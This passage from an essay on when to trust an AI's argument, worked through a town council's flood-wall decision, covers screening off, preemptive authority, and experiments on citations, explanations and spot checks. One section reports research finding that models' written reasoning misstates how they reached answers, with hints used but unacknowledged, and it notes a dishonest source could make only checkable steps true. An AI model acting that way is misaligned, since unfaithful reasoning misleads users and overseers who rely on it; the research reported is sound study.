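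By these standards the councillors understand part of the case for the wall. They can explain why a river level of 5.15 m means adding 40 cm to the wall, and they could do the same sum for the next town downstream if they had its figures. They can't explain why 60 years of peaks point to a 1% flood of 410 cubic metres per second, or work out the corresponding number for another river.

This understanding is little evidence that the AI is right. If the river model overestimates the 1% flood level by 20 cm, the councillors can still explain how 5.15 m leads to 40 cm. They may even feel surer of the figure because they can explain it, but the explanation gives them no more reason to believe the 5.15 m.

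## How much a partial check adds, and whether the source still counts

The council's afternoon in the archive has strengthened its case for raising the wall, but it isn't obvious by how much. That depends partly on whether the AI's reliability still matters once somebody has read its argument and checked what they can.

### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

One well-known view is that a good enough argument makes its author irrelevant. In *Argument Screens Off Authority*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. At first a listener, Arthur, hears only the claims, and gives the geologist's a 90% chance of being true and the boy's 10%. Both then present full, equally good technical cases, and Arthur finds that the references check out. If he knows enough to follow the details,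 the geologist now has at best a minor advantage.

Yudkowsky explains this by a chain of causes. When a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts come to believe it because of those arguments. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for the claim only because it suggests that good arguments exist. A listener who already has the arguments learns nothing further from the belief:

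P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

The left side is the probability that the claim is true given both the argument and the expert's belief, and the right side is its probability given the argument alone. In probability theory terms, the argument "screens off" the expert's belief. Yudkowsky compares this to a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and leaves the path slippery for 90% of the time it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should think there is a 9% chance that the path is slippery. Seeing the sprinkler running should raise that to 90%, and remembering that it is night shouldn't change it further.

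The equation holds only under two conditions. The listener must be able to follow the whole argument, because otherwise the technical parts are "just impressive noises". The argument must also contain everything the source relied on, including what it took from other authorities. If the source had evidence it didn't mention, its belief still carries information that the argument doesn't.

Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can eliminate reliance on authority. A good authority is more likely to know about any counterevidence, and hearing the evidence the authority considered doesn't remove that advantage. Judging the strength of an inference may also take intuitions that come only with thirty years of experience. He would give slightly more credence to a statement about Bayesian probability if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself.

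The economist Robin Hanson replied in the essay's comments that people rarely give full technical cases to audiences able to follow them, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought that people usually trust authority too much when they can partly evaluate the arguments. In 2024 another commenter made the opposite complaint, that a single flaw can invalidate an argument and someone who has evaluated only part of it may not find the flaw. The commenter added that popular cranks are good at pointing out things that look like flaws to an untrained audience.

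Both complaints can be right about the flood wall, because an argument can screen off its source for some steps and not for others. Once the clerk has read the survey, the AI's record of copying figures correctly is no longer evidence of the crest's height. The AI's record still matters a great deal for the flood curve and the river model. It also matters for step 10, because a source that knows more hydrology is more likely to have noticed anything missing.

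### The reasoning an AI gives and the reasoning behind its answer

Hanson's point that people leave out much of what convinced them also applies to AI systems, and there is experimental evidence for this. Language models often write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which the written steps differ from the process that produced the answer. In one, researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, while it added 36 and 59. It used something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, alongside ordinary addition. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one.

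In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards from the hint to write its derivation, using an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. In tests of this kind, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also describe silent corrections. In their example, a model works out the long side of a triangle as 16 and a few lines later uses the correct value of 13 without comment, so a reader who followed the written steps wouldn't reach the model's answer.

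Some models write a "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 such models questions with misleading hints and examined the 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of these cases (19.6% to 94.7%, depending on the model), the thinking text mentioned the hint but the answer didn't. In another 11.8%, neither mentioned it. Young searched for keywords such as "professor", so the counts miss acknowledgements in other words. Still, a council that reads only the answer would often see no sign of what had swayed the model.

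Planted hints are artificial, and some critics think such tests exaggerate the problem. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses mostly real users' conversations. The researchers edited the prompts to find out what caused a surprising response. In 26 of 30 attempts, for example, the model Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of numbers that a piece of code would produce. When the researchers renamed the code's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts. Gemma wasn't using a chain of thought, but when the researchers applied the method to reasoning models, they found many behaviours whose causes were hard to predict even from the visible reasoning.

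This is harmless where the listener can check the step completely, since 36 plus 59 is 95 however the model got there, but it is dangerous in unchecked steps. Suppose a councillor's question to the AI mentioned that a contractor had recommended raising the wall by 40 cm. The AI might have worked backwards from that figure, as the other model did from the hint, and chosen a river level of 5.15 m and an allowance of 15 cm because they bring the total to 40. All six of the council's checks would still succeed, and the council would mistake a repetition of the contractor's opinion for a second opinion.

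The council could test for this using Karvonen and colleagues' method. It would ask the AI the question again in a new conversation, leave out the contractor's figure, and check whether the AI still gave a river level of 5.15 m.

Unstated reasoning can also be better than the stated argument. The AI may have learned from data on hundreds of similar rivers that it never mentions, and if so, its recommendation deserves more trust than its ten steps alone would justify. In both cases Yudkowsky's equation fails, because a council that had read and understood every line could still learn something from the AI's track record.

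### Two gains from six checks

Some invented numbers help to separate what the council gains from reasons and what it gains from trust. Suppose the AI is equally likely to be careful or careless. If it is careful, it gets each step right with probability 0.99, and if it is careless, with probability 0.80. Suppose also that, for either kind of source, a mistake in one step makes a mistake in another no more likely. Before the council checks anything, the probability that all ten steps are right is

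½ × 0.99¹⁰ + ½ × 0.80¹⁰ ≈ 0.51.

A council with only bare testimony would be no better off, provided the AI had needed the same ten steps to reach its recommendation.

Now suppose that the council had worked out steps 1 to 6 for itself and included them in its question. The AI would deserve no credit for repeating them, so the council would have learned nothing about how careful it is. But only steps 7 to 10 could still be wrong, and the probability that all ten are right would be

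½ × 0.99⁴ + ½ × 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.69.

In fact the AI supplied the six steps, and the council found them correct. A careful source would get all six right with probability 0.99⁶, or about 0.94, and a careless one with probability 0.80⁶, or about 0.26. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, the probability that the AI is careful rises from 0.50 to 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.26), or about 0.78. The probability that all ten steps are right is then

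0.78 × 0.99⁴ + 0.22 × 0.80⁴ ≈ 0.84.

The rise from 0.51 to 0.69 comes from reasons, because the council knows that six of the steps are right and would know this whoever had written them. The further rise to 0.84 comes from trust, which the AI earned by passing a test it could have failed. This is a form of Goldman's indirect justification, in which the sign of expertise is accuracy rather than quick rebuttals in a debate. A councillor who thinks that copying a survey correctly shows nothing about skill with river models should stop at 0.69.

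Checks on easy steps could never raise the probability that the four unchecked steps were all right above 0.99⁴, or about 0.96, which is what it would be if the council were certain that the AI was careful. A failed check also lowers this probability by more than six successful checks raise it. If exactly one of the six steps had been wrong, the probability that the AI was careful would have dropped to about 0.13. Even if the council had corrected the mistake, the probability that steps 7 to 10 were all right would have fallen from 0.69 to 0.48.

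The checks may also add nothing. Suppose careful and careless sources both always get steps 1 to 6 right and differ only on steps 7 to 10. This is quite plausible for a modern AI, which may find it much easier to look up a building rule than to model a river. The probability that all ten steps are right is then 0.69 both before and after the checks, because the first six steps were already certain and a careless source would pass as easily as a careful one.

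So how much a partial check adds depends on whether the checked steps could have gone wrong, and on whether a source that got them wrong would probably get the others wrong too. The council chose its six steps because they were easy, but it would have learned more about the rest by drawing steps at random. A dishonest source can also deliberately ensure that the check adds nothing, by making only the checkable steps true.

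### Sound arguments and true conclusions

The 0.84 is the probability that every step of the argument is right. The probability that the wall needs to be 40 cm higher is a different number, because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

*A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) gives a flawed proof of Euclid's theorem that there is no largest prime number. The proof assumes that N is the largest prime, multiplies all the whole numbers up to N, and adds 1. No number from 2 to N divides the result, so the proof concludes that the result is a prime larger than N. But the result may not be prime. If N is 5, for example, it is 121, which is 11 × 11. The theorem is still true, and the correct proof claims only that the result has a prime factor larger than N.

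Mistakes in the AI's argument could cancel out too. If the 1% flood would reach 5.10 m instead of 5.15 m, and upstream building would add 20 cm instead of 15 cm, then steps 8 and 9 are both wrong and the wall still needs another 40 cm. In general,

P(conclusion) = P(sound) + P(unsound) × P(conclusion | unsound).

Suppose that if some step is wrong, there is still a 30% chance that the wall needs at least 40 cm. The council's probability for that conclusion is then 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.30, or about 0.89. The 30% has to come from evidence other than the argument, such as what neighbouring towns on the river have had to build.

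Multiplying probabilities in this way gives long arguments a low probability of being free of errors. At an average of one error per thousand steps, a proof of more than about 700 steps is more likely than not to contain an error. Yet mathematicians are almost certain of many theorems whose full proofs are far longer. *Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) offers a model of how such confidence can arise.

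Their model treats a proof as a network that links each claim to the claims it depends on. Belief travels along the links in both directions, so the axioms support the theorems, and an obviously true theorem also supports the axioms behind it. For instance, nobody needed Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica* to be convinced that 1 + 1 = 2, so its proof of this is mainly evidence for its axioms.

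In such a network, an error on one route matters less if there are others. If each step has a 1% chance of error, a single chain of 20 steps has an 18% chance of containing an error, whereas the chance that two independent 10-step chains to the same conclusion both contain one is below 1%. In a large network, the number of routes between two claims can grow fast enough to make up for the unreliability of each route. Once the error rate per step falls below a critical level, confidence in the whole proof jumps to near-certainty.

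Viteri and DeDeo ran the model on 48 proofs written for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, and on four works written for human readers. They assumed an error rate of 1% per step and a reader who starts out mildly inclined to believe each claim. The resulting confidence in the final theorem was above 99% for most of the Coq proofs. It was about 94% for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, partly because people writing for human readers don't cite a common lemma every time they use it. For Spinoza's *Ethics*, which sets out a philosophical system in the style of Euclid, it was about 91%.

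The jump can't happen in a simple chain, or in a tree where branches meet only at the conclusion. The AI's case for 40 cm has that simpler shape, so multiplying the probabilities is the right method. However, the council's graph of past floods, which put the level at 5.19 m, adds a second route to step 8. A few more such links from outside the AI would help, but they wouldn't turn a ten-step argument into a network of thousands of steps.

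The model also describes only how readers come to believe a proof, not whether they should. Doubt spreads along the links between claims as easily as confidence does, although a proof made up of tightly linked groups of claims can contain it. A proof with a fatal error may still convince everyone if it has enough plausible consequences. If readers rely too heavily on how plausible the conclusions look, their overall confidence can fall, because the axioms lose their influence and the extra routes disappear. A councillor would be relying on conclusions in this way if she judged every step by whether it led to the wall she already wanted.

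### Whether the council should set its own checks aside

The calculation assumed that the council's checks are reliable and that it should use them. Defenders of preemption deny that a listener should use her own reasons in this way once she has recognised an authority. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, holds that an authority's belief gives the listener a reason that replaces her other reasons on the matter rather than adding to them. She adapts this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, for whom, roughly, a person has authority over me if I would follow my own reasons better by doing what that person says than by trying to follow them directly. In Zagzebski's version, I should take a belief on authority when I conscientiously judge that doing so is more likely to give me the truth than working it out myself. If she is right, and the AI is an authority on flood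 walls, the ten steps give the council no better reason to believe the conclusion than bare testimony would.

The main argument for preemption is based on track records. Suppose an expert answers 95 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a novice 60, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on about 41 questions, and the expert will be right on 38 of those. A novice who sometimes trusts her own answer over the expert's will therefore do worse, on average, than one who never does. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) notes that the argument also counts against partial deference, since balancing one's own evidence against the authority's judgement risks lowering accuracy, but goes on to reject preemption for AI.

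Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption by a different argument, and uses "screens off" in the opposite direction from Yudkowsky. In its example, Einstein's judgement screens off the own reasons of a pupil called Sara. She learns that, according to Einstein, whether two events are simultaneous isn't a simple matter of yes or no, though her everyday experience suggests that it is. Einstein has almost certainly considered that kind of experience, and he is much better at weighing it. If Sara adds her experience to his verdict, her confidence will end up at least slightly different from his, and the difference will probably be a mistake, because she will have counted some evidence twice or weighed it badly.

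Yudkowsky and Grundmann disagree less than their slogans suggest, because their examples describe people in different positions. Yudkowsky's Arthur can follow the whole technical case, while Grundmann's Sara can follow almost none of it. The council is in Arthur's position when it reads the survey and in Sara's when it looks at the flood curve.

Grundmann limits preemption in ways that protect most of the council's checks. A listener can still rely on any evidence she has reason to think the expert lacks, and the AI may never have had access to the brass plate on the old mill. Grundmann defines a field of expertise partly by its methods, so skill in hydrology gives nobody an advantage in reading a brass plate. Preemption also lapses where there is reason to think that the same evidence allows several rational answers. That may be true of step 7, since competent statisticians could choose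 different curves for 60 flood peaks. But that would be a reason to ask another statistician, and wouldn't improve the council's own guess.

Preemption is also hard to apply to the AI because the council doesn't yet know whether the AI is an authority. If the AI is careless, it gets steps 7 to 10 all right only 41% of the time, and the council shouldn't let the AI's word replace its own reasons. The six checks help the council find out whether the AI is an authority. A defender of preemption can therefore accept the rise from 0.69 to 0.84, because it comes from evidence about the source.

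The checks would be useful even if the council already knew that the AI was careful. In that case, they would raise the probability that all ten steps are right from 0.90 to 0.96, removing more than half of the risk of a mistake. The track-record argument doesn't cover this benefit because it is based on comparing two people's answers to the whole question. The council is checking particular parts of the AI's answer, where a mistake would be easy to see, rather than making its own estimate of the right height for the wall.

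The listener's own mistakes don't change this much. Suppose the clerk misreads one survey in 20 and the AI one in 100. If they disagree about the height of the crest, the mistake is about five times as likely to be the clerk's, so she shouldn't just overrule the AI. She should reread the page or ask a colleague to, because the disagreement is her best chance of finding an error. The novice who answers 60 questions correctly can also learn something without overruling the expert. When the two agree, the expert is right 57 times out of 59, or 97% of the time, compared with 93% when they disagree. Grundmann could reply that this works only because their mistakes are independent, and that Sara has nothing to add that Einstein hasn't already considered. That seems correct, and it means that the value of a check depends on whether it adds something new.

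Preemption has an odd result when the listener and the authority already agree, as Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). If the clerk had read the survey before anyone asked the AI, under preemption she would have to stop relying on the survey and rely on the AI's word for the same 5.20 m. It is hard to see what she would gain. Jäger prefers a "Socratic" authority, who helps novices reweigh their own reasons. An AI can do this for the council by setting out ten steps, but not by answering only "40 cm".

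Lange thinks the standard objections to preemption are stronger when the authority is an AI. Users may assume that such a successful system has already taken their own reasons into account, and an AI doesn't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn them about a human expert. He also says that AI systems show no clear signs of failure. That is too strong for a system that sets out its steps, because a wrong crest height would be a clear sign.

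Lange instead treats the AI's output as one weighty reason among the user's others. The user defers by default, but reconsiders if the question lies outside the field in which the system has proved reliable, if the system shows bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has evidence that the AI probably didn't consider. The last condition is close to one of Grundmann's limits on preemption, and the two views give nearly the same advice about the flood wall. On both, the council may keep what it learned from the survey and the brass plate, and should look for a second expert on the flood curve. They differ over a councillor's hunch that 410 cubic metres per second sounds too high, which can be given a little weight on Lange's view but none on Grundmann's. Grundmann's answer is better here, because nobody on the council can say what a reasonable figure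 would be.

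## What readers' acceptance rests on in experiments

A listener can have good reasons for a conclusion but accept it because of something else. Philosophers say that someone has propositional justification when she has good reasons for a belief, and doxastic justification when she also believes it because of those reasons. A councillor who has read the survey, but accepts the 5.20 m crest only because the AI gave that figure, has propositional justification but not doxastic justification. The probabilities worked out for the council measure the reasons it has. They don't show what a councillor actually relies on, which is a psychological question that experiments can help to answer.

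If a reader accepts a conclusion purely because of the argument, changing the author's name on it should make no difference, and adding reasons that the reader doesn't check shouldn't make acceptance more likely. Suppose half the councillors receive the ten steps under the AI's name and half under a famous hydrologist's. Once they have all read the survey, both groups should be equally sure of the crest height. If the group given the hydrologist's name is surer of the flood curve, some of its confidence comes from the name. The prediction about unchecked reasons is harder to apply, because merely reading a reason is a slight check. A reader may notice that it is absurd or contradicts something else on the page.

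### Changing the author's name

In *The effect of authority on the persuasiveness of mathematical arguments*, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2009) tested whether naming an argument's author changes how persuasive people find it. The participants were 190 research mathematicians at Australian and British universities and 194 mathematics students at three highly ranked British universities. Each person read three short arguments on a website and rated how persuasive each one was on a slider from 0% to 100%. For each argument, the website randomly showed or hid the author's name.

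One argument, by the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers, supported the conjecture that a million sevens in a row occur somewhere in the decimals of π. It offered the observation that the digits seem to behave like random ones, which is not a proof. Another was a picture that J. E. Littlewood had offered as the only proof needed for a theorem about applying a function repeatedly. The last was a textbook proof by induction that the nth prime is at most 2^(2^(n−1)).

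In one of two later experiments, 71 mathematicians in the United States saw a harder proof by George Pólya instead of the textbook one. In the other, 214 mathematicians rated how far they were persuaded that the claim was true, based only on the information in the argument. The table gives the mean rating without the author's name, then with it.

| Argument | Students, experiment 1 | Mathematicians, experiment 1 | Mathematicians, experiment 2 | Mathematicians, experiment 3 |
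|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits of π (Gowers) | 46.1 → 50.8 | 35.8 → 45.9 | 27.8 → 40.0 | 24.2 → 35.8 |
| Picture (Littlewood) | 40.8 → 34.3 | 36.1 → 53.4 | 39.8 → 63.5 | 36.2 → 47.6 |
| Induction proof (textbook) | 74.1 → 75.0 | 82.2 → 80.3 | – | 90.4 → 83.9 |
| Area proof (Pólya) | – | – | 78.7 → 78.7 | – |

Gowers's name raised mathematicians' ratings by 10 to 12 points and Littlewood's by 11 to 24, even when they were told to judge only the argument. Naming the source of a formal proof had no detectable effect. The result for Pólya's proof is weak evidence by itself, since only 60 people rated it and the margin of error is about 15 points either way. The textbook proof is better evidence, because its ratings in the third experiment were lower with the name than without it.

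Inglis and Mejia-Ramos suggest that the pattern arises because an author's name affects only the doubt that remains after someone has read the argument. That is close to what screening off would predict. One mathematician commented that readers assume a reputable author would mention any contrary evidence he knew of. Using a name this way is sensible for the same reason that the AI's knowledge of hydrology matters at step 10.

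The students' response to Littlewood's picture fits this explanation less easily. Thirteen of the 36 students who commented on it objected that a picture isn't a proof, compared with 2 of 35 mathematicians, and Inglis and Mejia-Ramos infer that the students had too little doubt left for a name to influence them. But the experiments didn't measure doubt separately from persuasion, and the students' mean rating of 41 doesn't suggest that they firmly rejected the picture, though it could be an average of students who were sure in opposite directions.

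Ratings like these are also ambiguous. *How persuaded are you?* (2008), by the same two researchers, describes at least five ways people can interpret a question about how persuasive an argument is. One mathematician rated Gowers's argument 2% because he would have rejected such a manuscript for lack of rigour. The third experiment was reworded to address this ambiguity, and the names still affected the ratings.

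Weber, Inglis and Mejia-Ramos (2014) argue that mathematicians are sometimes highly convinced by authority and sometimes not fully convinced by a proof they have read. *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* reports interviews with nine mathematicians about six arguments, which were attributed to colleagues or to undergraduates. The mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on the supposed author. That may partly reflect different standards for a student's homework and a colleague's paper.

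Changing the label from a person to a machine gives less clear results. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers to nine searches on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Everyone in the comparison read the same text, presented to some as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results. The AI label lowered both trust in the text and willingness to share it with a friend. When Li and Aral reanalysed the data with another statistical test, only the result for trust changed significance level, so the effect on sharing is the safer finding.

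### Citations that few readers open

A citation makes a claim easier to check, but only for a reader who looks it up. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, each answer had zero, one or five citations. Each citation was a small numeral that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over it. For some readers the addresses were relevant, and for others the researchers had drawn them at random from earlier participants' questions.

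Mean trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Readers looked at the address of a citation for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (just under 10%), so most of those who saw citations judged the answers without knowing what the citations were. Random citations raised trust less than relevant ones. Ding and colleagues estimate that citations added about 0.39 points to trust, but that random ones added 0.27 less, for a gain of about 0.12.

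So few checks seem unlikely to account for that loss. If only the readers who checked could tell that the citations were random, their ratings would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27. But readers who checked random citations still rated those answers 7.55 on average. Some of the difference may therefore be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, which makes all these estimates look more certain than they are.

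Li and Aral found a similar effect in their much larger sample. Reference links raised trust in AI answers on average, and broken or invented links raised it as much as valid ones. The effect was stronger among people with less education and people who didn't work in technology. It was significant for three of the nine searches, including one about government policy on inflation, but not for the other six, which included gun control and vaccines.

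People who check citations differ from those who don't, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of checking. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, 42% of those who saw citations checked at least one, and men, liberals and city dwellers checked more often. More checking was associated with lower trust. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that people check when they are already suspicious, though checking may instead have lowered trust. If their explanation is right, a reader who doesn't check a citation is showing trust in the source.

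Links can also affect acceptance through the content of the pages they lead to. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people hard factual questions with answers from an invented AI called Theta. Some answers were right and some wrong, and each came with or without an explanation and with or without links. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. At least some participants must have used what they found in the linked pages, because a wrong answer with links looks as well supported as a right one. However, participants opened links only 22% to 28% of the time.

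### Explanations compared with evidence

AI systems often display their reasoning, which gives readers much more to inspect than a citation does. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers. Participants studied ten past decisions, then judged new candidates from scores for education and experience. For each candidate, they made a first choice, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final choice, earning 7.5 cents for every correct choice. After the first 20 candidates, they also saw a score for personality fit, which counted for more than either of the other scores. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

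One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking, another saw a short piece of its reasoning, and a third saw a longer version that reached the same recommendation in three ways. Before the personality scores appeared, people's final choices agreed with the AI 88.7% of the time without the reasoning and 90.7% with the long version. After the scores appeared, agreement was 77.3% without the reasoning and 81.7% with the long version. The short version had about the same effect as the long one.

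The reasoning raised agreement even when participants knew it left out the most important score. They still used the personality scores, since agreement fell in every group once they had them, but those who saw the reasoning used them less. Having the scores improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the group that saw no reasoning and by 15.0 in the group that saw the long version. The title's phrase "crowds out" is rather strong for a loss of about three points.

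The equal effects of the short and long versions don't show whether people responded to the content of the reasoning or only to the sight of it. The long version added two more ways of getting from the same scores to the same recommendation, and a careful reader might also have ignored these because they add little. The experiment didn't record whether anyone compared the reasoning with the ten past decisions.

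Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 participants to judge whether an AI had correctly extracted facts from three articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 70% of the AI's answers were correct. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and a third had only an explanation written by a language model.

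People accepted 71.5% of the answers when they had the full article, 64.7% when they had the three paragraphs, and 86.5% when they had the explanation. Those with the explanation took 25 seconds per answer, compared with 46 for those with the full article, and they also had more trust in the AI that had extracted the facts. The kind of support affected acceptance mainly for lists and summaries, and much less for short answers such as a location. This resembles the result for mathematicians, who responded to a famous name only when the argument itself left them in doubt.

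Participants who saw explanations had no article to compare the explanations with, so they had to take the facts in them on trust. The researchers also gave them more reason for trust than the real procedure justified, by telling them that a different AI would judge whether each answer was correct and explain why. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, though it sometimes disputed a wrong one anyway. Someone who believes that a second system has checked an answer can reasonably accept it more readily.

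Readers behave differently when the evidence is beside the explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, each with an AI's verdict, its degree of certainty and two documents that opened with a click on the same screen. Two groups also received written explanations that quoted the documents. Of all participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. For some readers, the explanation took the place of the documents, since 83% of those without an explanation opened everything, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

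Participants also reported what they had based each decision on, and could give more than one answer. They named the documents for 68% of decisions, the explanation for 52%, the AI's verdict for 41% and their own knowledge for 20%. People who trusted the AI more used the explanations somewhat more and the documents somewhat less. These figures reflect only what people thought had influenced them, and the mathematicians' ratings suggest that a name can influence even people who are trying to judge only the argument.

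People who read the evidence themselves still judged its sources. Warren and colleagues had removed the documents' origins and told participants to treat all the documents as reasonably reliable, but people tried to guess where they came from. Some took statistics as a sign of a respectable source. A reader who turns from the AI's explanation to a document still has to decide whether to believe the document, just as the clerk who checks the crest height relies on the surveyor.

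### Explanations that help a reader verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an AI's explanation improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. The paper's standard of success is that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

Suppose an AI says that there is a way through a maze and draws the route. Finding the route may take a long search, but anyone can trace it and confirm that it crosses no walls, much as anyone can check the counterexample to Euler's conjecture. If the drawn route hits a wall, that doesn't show that no other route exists. The explanation also has to support the specific claim. If the AI says that the left exit is the nearest of three, a route to that exit doesn't show that the other two are farther away.

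Most explanations in the experiments that Fok and Weld review don't help people verify the AI's answer. They list the factors that influenced the AI, such as a defendant's age in a prediction of reoffending, and knowing the factors doesn't tell anyone whether the prediction will come true. Of the 29 comparisons in the review, five used explanations that enabled verification, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, and they already knew the studies' results when they did.

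The later experiments mostly agree with the theory. Irons and colleagues showed people three paragraphs that let them compare an answer with the article's own words, which saved time with no significant loss of accuracy overall. Chen and colleagues showed hiring managers reasoning that gave them no way to determine whether a candidate's personality should change the decision, and it reduced the benefit they got from knowing the personality score. Warren and colleagues' explanations cited passages that readers could open, and didn't make people significantly more likely to use the AI's wrong verdicts.

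But a theory of when explanations improve decisions doesn't explain why people accept the answers. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, citations made answers easier to check, and trust rose even though readers left about nine in ten cited answers unchecked. Someone can likewise accept a route that an AI draws through a maze without tracing it. She could get an excellent reason to believe the route works by tracing it, but she relies on the AI instead. She may also treat the fact that the AI showed a route as a sign that the route is good. That gives her a reason to trust the AI, but she still hasn't checked whether the route crosses a wall.

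### Trust that is well placed, and mixed with reasons

Relying on a source instead of an argument can be reasonable. Fok and Weld distinguish two standards that researchers often conflate. Under the outcome-graded standard, a person relies on an AI appropriately if she accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones. Under the strategy-graded standard, which they prefer, she does so if she accepts its answer whenever she should expect it to do better than she would. By that second standard, deferring to a far more accurate AI is sensible even on the rare occasion when it is wrong.

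Chen and colleagues designed their experiment so that the AI was more accurate than the hiring managers before the managers had the personality scores. At that stage, agreeing with the AI more often was the better policy, whether the managers had followed its reasoning or were merely impressed by it. The extra agreement became harmful once they had the scores, which gave them important information the AI lacked. The display of reasoning influenced people in both halves of the experiment, but only the second half shows that the influence did harm.

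Readers also combine reasons and trust in ways that a single rating can't separate. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (Thinh, Du and colleagues, 2026) observed 22 people checking claims in an article based on data. They could ask an AI for a verdict, chat with it, look through the data table or draw charts. Some asked the AI first and then confirmed its answer in the data, some did the reverse, and others did both side by side. Their trust in the AI grew when the tools agreed and fell when its answers were inconsistent. The sample is too small to show how common each habit is, but it does show people using their own checks as evidence about the AI, which is how the council's chance of a fully correct argument rose from 0.69 to 0.84.

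When checks and trust would each be enough for a reader to accept a claim, removing one may have no effect. Suppose the clerk would accept the crest height from the survey alone and also from the AI's word alone. Replacing the AI's name with a stranger's wouldn't lower her confidence, and neither would hiding the survey. An experimenter who only replaced the name would conclude that she relies on the survey, and one who only hid the survey would conclude that she relies on the AI. The mathematicians' indifference to the name on a formal proof is ambiguous in the same way, because some of them may have accepted a familiar kind of proof without working through every line.

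A better experiment would vary both the name attached to an argument and readers' chance to check it, and record which steps each reader verified. If checking gives readers reasons they use, a famous name should matter less for the steps they verified than for the others, even within a single argument.

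## Spot checks of individual steps

A reader who doesn't have time to verify every step of a long argument can do a spot check, as auditors do with invoices. She verifies a few steps, chosen at random or by her, and treats the results as evidence about the rest.

Spot checks can provide evidence about how error-prone the source is, which matters for everything else it says. The council's growing trust in a careful AI was a gain of this kind. Spot checks can also provide evidence about whether this particular argument is sound, but five checks may provide almost none, even if they are useful for judging the source.

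### The chance of catching a flaw

Suppose an argument has n steps, k of them flawed, and a checker draws m different steps at random. Write C(n, m) for the number of ways to choose m things out of n. Of these equally likely selections, C(n − k, m) contain only sound steps and so miss every flaw. Therefore

P(at least one flaw caught) = 1 − C(n − k, m) / C(n, m).

A checker who examines 5 of an argument's 50 steps at random has a 10% chance of catching a single flaw. With ten flaws, the chance of missing them all is 40/50 × 39/49 × 38/48 × 37/47 × 36/46, or about 0.31, so the checker catches at least one 69% of the time.

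| Flawed steps out of 50 | 5 checks | 10 checks | 25 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 28% | 50% | 88% |
| 10 | 69% | 92% | over 99.9% |

If one of an argument's n steps is flawed, checking m steps at random catches the flaw with probability m/n. For a 95% chance of catching it in a 50-step argument, a checker has to read 48 steps, which is almost as much work as reading them all. If ten of the steps are flawed, 12 checks are enough for a 95% chance of catching at least one.

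The formula assumes that the checker can check any step and recognises a flaw when she sees one. If she recognises only 80% of them, her 10% chance drops to 8%. The council can't check steps 7 to 10, so it has no chance of catching a flaw there, however often it draws from the first six.

Passing a few spot checks is weak evidence that a proof is sound if an unsound proof would have few bad steps. Suppose a checker starts with even odds that a 50-step proof is sound, and that an unsound one has exactly one bad step. An unsound proof would pass five random checks 90% of the time, so passing them lowers the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 0.9/1.9, or 47%. If unsound proofs had ten bad steps each, it would fall to 24%.

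Estimating the source's error rate takes a different calculation. If a share p of the claims in a long text is wrong, the chance that m random checks all pass is about (1 − p)^m, regardless of the text's length. Five checks would all pass about 5% of the time even if 45% of the claims were wrong, so by the usual 5% standard, five passes rule out only error rates above about 45%. Ruling out error rates above 5% takes 59 passes, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

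### Separate claims and linked steps

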